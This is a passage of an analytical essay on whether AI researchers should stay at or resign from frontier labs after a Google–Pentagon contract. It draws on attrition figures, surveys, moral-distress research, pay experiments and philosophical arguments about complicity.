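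DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the year before Zeki's report, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. SignalFire had already found in 2025 that engineers were nearly 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than to go the other way, so the Pentagon contract cannot have started this movement. It may have added to it, because Anthropic was the one lab that had refused the Pentagon.

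### Low morale at DeepMind, and Jeff Dean's exit

Three current and two former DeepMind employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures. Rivals were offering large sums in cash, and shares in OpenAI and Anthropic were likely to be worth much more once those companies went public. Staff were also frustrated that Google was behind in the AI race, and morale was sinking. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reported "a groundswell of pushback" from employees, and some company sources partly blamed low morale for delays to the Gemini 3.5 Pro model.

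None of those five people listed the Pentagon contract as a cause, but one complaint did concern values. DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research and moved people from open-ended science to Gemini. A former engineer said that people hired before 2023 had expected to work in a research lab but found themselves building products for Google. Thirteen of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have left. Someone who joined to do research and ends up building products may feel that the company has abandoned its purpose, even if they have no view about war.

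Jeff Dean's departure from Google in August 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether someone left in protest. Dean had signed a pledge against autonomous weapons and a court brief supporting Anthropic, and he left four months after Google signed its classified contract. Those facts could suggest protest, but he left to found Discovery Loop, and Google is investing in the company and will supply its cloud computing. That would be an odd arrangement if he were cutting ties on moral grounds. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a social purpose against profit. According to Axios, Dean told the New York Times that the founders might make decisions that were not in the company's purest financial interests.

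That remark expresses a wish for freedom from commercial pressure, which a person can have while also being uneasy about a contract. But Dean has not mentioned the contract as a reason. The resignation should therefore not be counted as a protest or taken as evidence that Dean was content with the deal.

A clearly stated reason for leaving may be incomplete. In the summer of 2026, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines announced that she was leaving because the role was taking a toll on her health and she wanted a more focused position. Days later, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI, as Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) recounts. Her stated reasons can still be true, but a record made on the day of her announcement would have missed the move to OpenAI.

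### Surveys of AI professionals

Petitions and resignations show the views of people who feel strongly enough to act. Surveys can also reach those who approve of military work or don't mind it.

The best-known survey on the question, published in 2020, is now dated. Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked 160 AI professionals for their views on research funded by the US Department of Defense. Most were positive or neutral about working on it. Respondents were more willing to take on humanitarian projects than battlefield ones. The paper's title quotes two of their answers, "Cool Projects" and "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine". The sample is large enough to show that the profession was divided, but too small to compare companies.

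In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They asked whether other researchers should work on particular military uses of AI, not whether respondents would do so themselves. More than half strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons. Far fewer objected to work on software for military logistics.

The answers depended heavily on which use the question was about. This fits the open letter of February 2026, in which staff at Google and OpenAI objected to only two uses. A contract that allows any lawful use gives researchers no way to act on such distinctions.

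Opinion may have moved in either direction since then. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made defence work more respectable to many engineers, while general-purpose models made it a much more immediate prospect for people who had never expected to do any. A good successor to these surveys would ask a random sample of staff at named labs about the actual contract terms, and guarantee that their employers could not see the answers.

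### The size of the protest

Dividing signatures and resignations by headcount gives some sense of scale.

| Group | People | Workforce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the 2026 letter against classified work, measured against all of Alphabet | about 1,000 | roughly 190,000 | 0.5% |
| The same letter, if every signatory worked at DeepMind | about 1,000 | roughly 6,000 | 17% |
| Left DeepMind in 2026 and publicly cited military work | 3 | roughly 6,000 | 0.05% |
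| Left Anthropic in 2026 and publicly cited catastrophic risk | 2 or 3 | roughly 5,000 | about 0.05% |

A DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan in May gave the total of about 1,000 signatures. The three people who left DeepMind are Alex Turner, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori. At Anthropic, Coxon and Joe Benton clearly belong in the count, but Mrinank Sharma's letter was too general to tell whether he does.

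The first two rows describe the same letter, yet one share is more than thirty times the other. The lower figure understates support for it among those who build Gemini, because Alphabet's workforce includes salespeople and data-centre technicians who have little to do with the model. The higher figure is an overestimate, since some signatories worked elsewhere in Google.

Signatures can undercount objectors. Signing carried some risk, because Google had dismissed about 50 people after the Nimbus sit-ins and DeepMind's British contracts banned criticism for life. Nolan's source said that some colleagues had not heard of the letter, because Google did not discuss the contract internally. Signatures can also overstate how strongly people object, since signing takes a minute and some people sign to support a friend. Nobody circulated a petition in favour of the contract, so there is no comparable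 count of its supporters.

The counts of resignations are probably too low because they omit people who leave quietly and people who had several reasons but gave the least controversial one. Reporters also prefer to write about senior people and those who post a dramatic statement. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) was one of many articles about Coxon. A researcher who resigned the same week with a polite email to the team would have received no coverage. Heavy coverage of one person can also make a few departures look like many.

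Retention figures cannot settle the matter either. At SignalFire's rate, a workforce of 6,000 would lose about 700 people in an ordinary year. If ten people had left DeepMind over military work for each of the three who said so publicly, those 30 departures would add half a percentage point to attrition. A change that small would be hard to distinguish from departures for higher pay at Meta or to found a company. The labs could therefore have a real problem with moral distress that no outside measurement would detect, or they could have almost none.

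Thirty departures might still matter a great deal if the people leaving were important enough, as the fuss over Dean suggests. Zeki's count excludes managers and executives, so it would miss some of the most important departures, probably including that of René Mayrhofer, who was a director.

### How researchers measure moral distress

AI companies lack a tested way to measure moral distress, but nursing has one. Elizabeth Epstein and colleagues published the current standard questionnaire in 2019. It lists 27 situations, such as having to give treatment that the respondent thinks is not in the patient's interest. Respondents rate how often each one happens and how distressing it is, both from 0 to 4. Multiplying the two ratings gives up to 16 points per situation, for a maximum total of 432. A situation that is rare but very distressing can therefore score the same as one that is frequent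 but only mildly distressing.

The team tested it on 653 nurses, doctors and other health workers. Those considering leaving their jobs averaged about 168 points, and the others about 94. The gap is more than one standard deviation, which is very large for research of this kind.

The link between moral distress scores and thinking about leaving is weaker evidence about resignations than it seems. Many people who think about leaving never do. Respondents were also asked whether they were considering leaving *because of* moral distress, so some link with the score is built in. Everyone answered at a single point in time, and someone who has already decided to go may remember the job as worse than it was.

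The link between moral distress and leaving probably holds for AI researchers too, because nothing about it depends on hospitals, but it may be stronger or weaker. A nurse who quits can usually find similar work at similar pay nearby, whereas an AI researcher may forfeit millions of dollars. But a researcher with savings can afford months without work, which most nurses cannot. The questionnaire's list of situations would also need rewriting, and one new item might be "I improve a system whose uses I am not allowed to know about". A lab could run the questionnaire every year at almost no cost, and would learn more from it than from counting signatures.

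### Experiments on pay, values and politics

Economists have tested whether people accept less money to work for an employer they admire. Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a data-entry business and advertised jobs at different rates of pay, telling only some applicants about the firm's charitable work. Mentioning it brought in 25 per cent more applicants, about as many as a 36 per cent rise in wages would have. In experiments on two online job markets, Vanessa Burbano found that workers asked for somewhat lower pay when they learned that the employer was socially responsible, and that the best performers lowered their requests the most.

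Burbano's result for top performers is suggestive because labs compete for such people. But the tasks were short and poorly paid, and the experiments measured whom a firm attracts rather than whom it keeps. Nobody knows whether a researcher would give up 36 per cent of a multimillion-dollar package, which would be a far larger loss in dollars but would hurt less.

A later experiment by Burbano is closer to the disputes at OpenAI. She hired online workers and told some of them where the employer stood on a contested political issue. Workers who disagreed with the employer did less optional extra work than those who were told nothing, while workers who agreed did not do measurably more. If this carries over to AI labs, a lab whose president takes a political side would lose some effort from staff who disagree and gain little from those who agree. The same would apply to Anthropic's support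 for AI safeguards, if any of its staff dislike it.

Studies of actual departures are consistent with this. Vyacheslav Fos, Elisabeth Kempf and Margarita Tsoutsoura matched senior executives of large American companies with voter registration records, and found that those whose party differed from most of their team's were more likely to leave. Sekou Bermiss and Rory McDonald found a similar pattern in private equity firms. Neither study randomly assigned people to teams, so other differences between those who left and their colleagues may explain the departures.

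These studies also compare people with their colleagues, whereas the critics inside OpenAI disagreed with the company's president, Greg Brockman. Political donations by OpenAI staff suggest that a researcher who disliked Brockman's giving had plenty of like-minded colleagues, which could make it easier to stay.

### Money and the mission

Labs spend heavily to keep people. OpenAI has paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and offered more shares than its competitors, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. The company also sped up vesting for new employees, which helps with recruitment but gives them less financial reason to stay. If a $2 million grant vests evenly over two years instead of four, resigning after eighteen months means forfeiting $500,000 rather than $1.25 million.

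High pay does not always retain staff. Meta was offering more than $2 million a year in 2025 and still losing people to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff*. The post mentions only about three cases, and its author, Deedy Das, works for Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, and he said people were staying anyway, according to OODA Loop's summary of an interview with him.

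SignalFire attributed Anthropic's retention to its culture, including the freedom it gives researchers. Belief in the mission probably helps too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of expecting to get rich. According to Sacra, an investment research site, investors raised their valuation of Anthropic from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026, so employees who stayed out of conviction during those months were also making a great deal of money.

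The mission can also cause discontent, because people who joined for it will notice when the company changes. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes tension between people who believe in the original purpose and people attracted by the share sale, and a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Kedrosky expects a division over money too, because early employees got their shares cheaply and recent hires got theirs at much higher prices.

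In February 2026 Anthropic arranged for current and former employees to sell $5 billion to $6 billion worth of shares. Its shares began trading publicly on 19 November, and that morning Palazzolo expected many employees to become millionaires, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* Companies commonly stop staff from selling for some months after a listing, so any exodus would probably come in 2027. Some of those who left would be objectors who could finally afford to resign, and others would have made enough money to stop working.

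## The arguments for staying and for leaving

A researcher who can afford to resign still has to decide whether resigning would do any good, and whether the decision should depend on that.

### George the chemist

Philosophers have argued over a similar choice since 1973, when Bernard Williams published "A Critique of Utilitarianism". Williams imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. George is in poor health and cannot find work, and his wife's job, which supports them and their small children, strains the family. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague replies that the work will continue without him, and that the next candidate has no such scruples and would speed up the research.

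If only results matter, George should take the job, because his family gets an income and the weapons arrive more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer for George, and objected to the idea that it was obvious. He held that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, rather than for what others do after they refuse. A person who must drop their deepest commitments whenever a calculation goes against them loses their integrity, by which Williams meant acting from what one really cares about.

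Williams accepted that people with scruples might sometimes be right to act against them. In the same essay, a captain is about to shoot twenty captives but offers to free nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots the other one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it. A safety researcher who believes that staying makes a catastrophe less likely might claim to be in Jim's position. But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, and George knows who would replace him, while the researcher has to guess both.

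### Would a replacement be worse?

The older chemist assumes that somebody else would fill the post and would care less. The first assumption is doubtful at a frontier lab, because few people can train the best models. A lab that loses a strong researcher may have to hire a weaker one, leave some of the work undone, or recruit from a rival, which then has a gap of its own.

Two common reasons for staying also conflict. A researcher cannot easily claim both that leaving would change nothing, because others could do the job, and that the company listens to them because it cannot do without them. The claims are consistent only if the researcher's skills are common but their conscience is rare. That might be true of someone who decides whether a model is safe to release, since the job gives them chances to act on their conscience. Someone who makes Gemini run faster gets few such chances. George,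 the chemist in Bernard Williams's thought experiment, would have helped mainly by working with less zeal than the other candidate, which an AI researcher could do only by deceiving their employer.

The second assumption can be unfair to the replacement. In Williams's story, George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research. A successor at DeepMind may care just as much as the person who left and still think the contract is right.

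People also make the replaceability argument about companies. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely considers the objection that OpenAI or SpaceX would supply the Pentagon if Google withdrew. He answers that staff at those companies have leverage too, and that one refusal sets a precedent for others. So far the evidence is mostly against him. Palantir took over Maven after Google left, and Anthropic's refusal in 2026 did not stop its rivals from signing.

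### Degrees of complicity

Even a researcher who changes nothing by leaving may not want to take part. Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and the philosopher Robert Goodin examine this concern in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They treat complicity, roughly, as contributing to a wrong that somebody else commits, and they think it comes in degrees. How much blame a contributor deserves depends on four things:

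- how bad the wrong is
- how responsible the contributor is for helping, given what they knew and how freely they acted
- how much the help contributes
- how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose

The first three factors roughly multiply, so a very small contribution to a terrible wrong may deserve little blame. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose adds blame separately.

Lepora and Goodin argue that being replaceable does not remove complicity, because complicity requires only that the help could have been essential in some realistic version of events. A getaway driver, for example, has helped with a robbery even if the gang had another driver waiting.

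They also think complicity can be the right choice overall. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, some of the people who had carried it out controlled refugee camps in Zaire and diverted aid. MSF's French section withdrew late that year, while other sections stayed longer to treat the refugees. The doctors who stayed may have been right to do so even if their work helped the killers.

A DeepMind researcher who opposes the Pentagon contract does not share its purpose and adds only a little to what the military receives. How much the researcher knows is harder to assess. One researcher told Fortune that "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways", with too little oversight to prevent harm. Not knowing how the military uses a model reduces the blame but does not remove it, because people are also responsible for what they should have found out. A researcher who knows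 that the Pentagon insisted on being allowed every lawful use has had some warning.

The small size of each contribution may also be a poor excuse. The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager notices losing a single bean, but they all go hungry. Thousands of engineers who each improve a model slightly are in a similar position to the bandits if its use turns out to be wrong.

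### A seat at the table

Demis Hassabis gives a different reason for staying, that people inside a company can shape its decisions. He told his biographer that being part of the discussions would let him help decide safety issues, and that he and Google's executives would "rack up successes together", giving the executives reason to trust him.

Because companies negotiate contracts in private, someone outside may hear about a bad clause only after the contract is signed. Influence from inside also leaves little evidence, because nobody announces a proposal that an executive talked the company out of. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse.

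To people who say they stay in order to steer, Turner replies, "What steering?" The Pentagon contract may be the clearest red line the Gemini project ever faces, and by his account objectors did not get a single binding provision.

This argument is persuasive about the contract but does not settle whether insiders have influence elsewhere. The contract was the clearest case but also one of the hardest to influence, because the government had just punished Anthropic for refusing similar terms. Google withdrew from the drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review, so insiders can apparently stop some projects when the pressure is lower. Employees therefore have a reasonable case for staying to influence such projects, but less evidence that staying prevents the worst contracts.

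Andreas Kirsch agrees with Turner in his essay "Trust is not Governance". He has also described the history that he thinks any defence of Hassabis's approach must address. DeepMind reportedly made an independent ethics board a condition of its sale to Google in 2014. The board met once, in 2015, and Google then effectively abandoned it. Kirsch also cites the weapons pledge that Google dropped, and calls the Pentagon contract the "litmus test" of relying on trust.

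Hassabis could answer that this history supports his distrust of boards and fixed rules, since the ethics board and the 2018 principles both failed. Turner replies that a person with a say in the company's decisions faces the same pressure and has worse incentives, such as shares in the company, friendships with colleagues and a self-image tied to the job. An individual's advice also leaves no record that staff can inspect.

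The safeguards that failed at DeepMind were all ones that Google could drop by itself. Turner wants binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve, and eventually legislation. Hassabis's view is more convincing as an account of what one executive could get from Google than as a reason for the public to be satisfied with that.

Hassabis has also used his position to argue for outside rules. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes his July proposal for a standards body modelled on the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers. Frontier labs would at first volunteer their models for safety testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Running a lab probably helped him get attention for the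 proposal, though Geoffrey Hinton has received wide attention since leaving one.

Three weeks later Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that one engineer said the company had already been moving reporting lines away from him, and that some staff wondered whether Google would eventually phase him out. A Google spokesperson called the new role an expanded one and said that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Either way, a contract term is more durable than trust between particular people, because it still applies after a reorganisation removes them from their jobs.

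### Quiet resistance

A reader of Turner's essay suggested a third course, in which a company signs what the government wants and then carries it out badly. The reader compared this to wartime Bulgaria, a German ally that let administrative problems get in the way of deporting Jews. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because open protest by members of parliament and the Orthodox Church was the main reason Jews were not deported from Bulgaria proper in 1943. The government did deport more than 11,000 people from territory it occupied.

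Turner answered that the contract leaves little room for such tactics, since Google must help adjust its safety filters and cannot veto uses. He also did not believe that anyone in charge wanted to try. Individual staff could work slowly in secret, and the DeepMind union campaign has considered something similar. According to Lovely, participants in its proposed "research strikes" would avoid detection by still making minor updates. But secret resistance does not give managers an argument or demand to respond to. It also deceives colleagues who may believe in the work.

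### Safety research and access to models

Another reason for safety researchers to stay is access to models. Outsiders usually see a frontier model only after its release, or earlier on terms the lab sets. Someone inside can study it during training, when it may be easier to correct. If a lab is going to build dangerous systems anyway, it seems better for people who understand the danger to have access to them.

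That access is useful only if the lab provides resources and acts on what its researchers find. Jan Leike's team at OpenAI had access but not enough computing power. Safety work can also make a product easier to sell, because executives can point to it when a customer or regulator has doubts. If Turner is right that Gemini will run in sealed military data centres, staying at Google would give researchers no access to the deployment that worried him most.

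### Ten engineers or one star

Investors' reaction to Jeff Dean's departure gives some support to Turner's view that a few irreplaceable people matter more to Google than many ordinary engineers. Alphabet's shares closed 4 per cent lower on the day it was announced, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, but investors also learned of Hassabis's change of role that day.

Irreplaceable employees do not put pressure on a company over a contract just by leaving. In one week in June, Nolan reports, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Neither is known to have made the contract an issue, so in Hirschman's terms these were exits without voice, a serious loss to Google that put no pressure on it to change the contract's terms.

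Turner preferred a single star because he feared that retention bonuses would split a larger group. Suppose ten people threaten to resign, and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing the money. If the threat works only when all ten refuse, it succeeds about 11 per cent of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). A single star with the same chance of refusing would succeed 80 per cent of the time. But if Google would give in when at least seven of the ten refuse, the group succeeds about 88 per cent of the time. Turner's claim therefore depends on how many people the group can lose and still succeed.

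The calculation also assumes that people decide independently. But a member who sees two colleagues accept bonuses may conclude that the threat is over and accept one too, which is what Turner feared. A group could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand how many members it can lose and still be effective.

Google has used money this way before. When DeepMind's founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised pay and share awards for them and their staff, and they stayed, according to a New York Times report that Lovely quotes. Turner considered people like the founders irreplaceable, so it seems that money can persuade stars to stay too.

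A mass threat to leave has also succeeded. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within days. Their position was unusually strong because Microsoft had offered them jobs and Altman's return protected a planned sale of their shares. Opponents of a Pentagon contract have to ask colleagues to act against their own financial interests, which makes a similar majority unlikely.

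### Threats and freedom to speak

Turner argues that if people who signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons stay after their company sells AI without binding limits, every future negotiator will learn that the signatories will not act on their pledge, and will trust their next promise less. He says their only honest options are to explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer hold to it, or quit.

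The first option may be more open than Turner allows, because the pledge does not define "support". But he is right that silence makes it hard for anyone to rely on the signatories. Dean did leave in August, but without citing the contract. Unless a chief scientist names a contract as the reason for leaving, the company won't know to consider the risk of another such departure in its next negotiation.

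Leaving also frees people to speak, as it did Turner. How much freedom they gain depends on the employer, since Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed with much of Coxon's warning while still working at Anthropic. But former staff stop learning what the company is doing, so their testimony becomes less useful over time.

### A numerical example

Suppose an engineer believes that a contract will cause 1,000 units of harm, and that their own work adds another 10 units a year. If they leave, there is an 80 per cent chance that the company replaces them with someone less careful, who would add 12 units a year. The expected harm from the post would be 9.6 units a year (80 per cent of 12), only slightly less than the 10 units if they stayed.

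The engineer might also get the contract cancelled, which would prevent the full 1,000 units. They estimate the chance at 0.5 per cent if they spend the year arguing from inside the company and 1 per cent if they resign publicly. Leaving quietly has no effect on the contract.

| Choice | Harm from the post | Expected harm prevented | Net harm in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and argue | 10 | 5 | 5 |
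| Leave quietly | 9.6 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Leave publicly | 9.6 | 10 | −0.4 |

With these numbers, leaving publicly is best and leaving quietly is worst. How likely the company is to fill the post affects only the choice between staying and leaving quietly, which would be better than staying if the post were likely to remain empty. Even if the company were certain to find a less careful replacement, leaving publicly would score 2, still better than the 5 for staying.

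That choice depends on how much influence the engineer has inside the company compared with outside. If a public resignation had a 0.4 per cent chance of success instead of 1 per cent, it would score 5.6 and staying would be slightly better. Nobody can estimate such chances to within half a percentage point. The chances also differ greatly between people, since a famous researcher's resignation is more likely to make international news than a junior engineer's.

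An insider can also try again every year, whereas a public resignation happens only once. If an insider's chance of success stays at 0.5 per cent a year, staying for three years scores about 15, which is better than the 18.8 for resigning publicly at the start. Staying for three years and then resigning publicly is better still, at about 5, provided that cancelling the contract at that point would still prevent all the harm. But repeating the calculation a year later would favour another year's delay. Daniel Kokotajlo's idea of moral debt describes how people can keep delaying indefinitely.

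Williams would object that the table treats harm the engineer causes as interchangeable with harm a replacement causes. Someone who agrees with him might resign quietly despite that option's poor score, because they refuse to do the work themselves.

### Defence work as a duty

The example assumes that the contract does harm. For an engineer who thinks it will protect people, cancelling it would be harmful, and staying to do the work well could be an obligation. Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska argue in *The Technological Republic* (2025) that Silicon Valley's engineers owe a debt to the country that made their industry possible and should help to defend it. Karp runs Palantir, which profits when people accept this argument, but it still has force because engineers benefit from national security like everyone else and few other people can build these systems.

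A related argument is about who should set limits on military AI. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, the Pentagon sees a lab that restricts lawful military uses as being like an aircraft maker that forbids a particular mission. Voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. Platformer replies that there are essentially no federal laws on military AI, and none on autonomous weapons, so "all lawful use" permits almost anything. This weakens the claim that elected representatives have already set the limits, but it does not show that companies or their staff should set them instead. An engineer could reasonably help supply the military while pressing Congress to legislate.

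A duty to help defend one's country need not include a duty to accept every military contract. Many countries with conscription have let conscientious objectors serve in other ways, and an engineer might work on missile defence but refuse to work on target selection. The argument that staff owe the United States a debt is weaker for DeepMind's staff in London, many of whom are not American, though some may feel a similar duty to allied democracies.

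### Career advice

People who want to reduce the risks of AI often ask whether they should join a frontier lab. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good through their careers, has recommended some safety and security jobs at labs but warned that jobs that mainly make models more capable may do harm.

Raymond Arnold, who helps to run the forum LessWrong, argued in July 2024 that 80,000 Hours should stop advertising any jobs at OpenAI, including safety jobs. He cited the company's exit agreements and its failure to provide the computing power it had promised for safety research. 80,000 Hours kept listing some safety and security roles there because it thought they could still do a lot of good. The two sides disagreed more about whether a good researcher could achieve much at OpenAI despite its record than about the record itself.

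People with savings can follow advice to leave more easily. One reader urged Turner to show that he was doing well after resigning, so that people with less money would believe that others would support them if they left too. Turner describes a principle as a commitment made in advance. Someone who joins a lab to influence it could apply this idea by writing down, before starting, what would make them resign and what they expect to have achieved by a certain date. That would make it harder to keep finding reasons to stay another year.

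Lovely also argues against waiting. Researchers have leverage because labs cannot yet train better models without them, but the labs are working to automate that job. Anyone who saves their influence for a later, more important dispute may no longer be needed when it comes.
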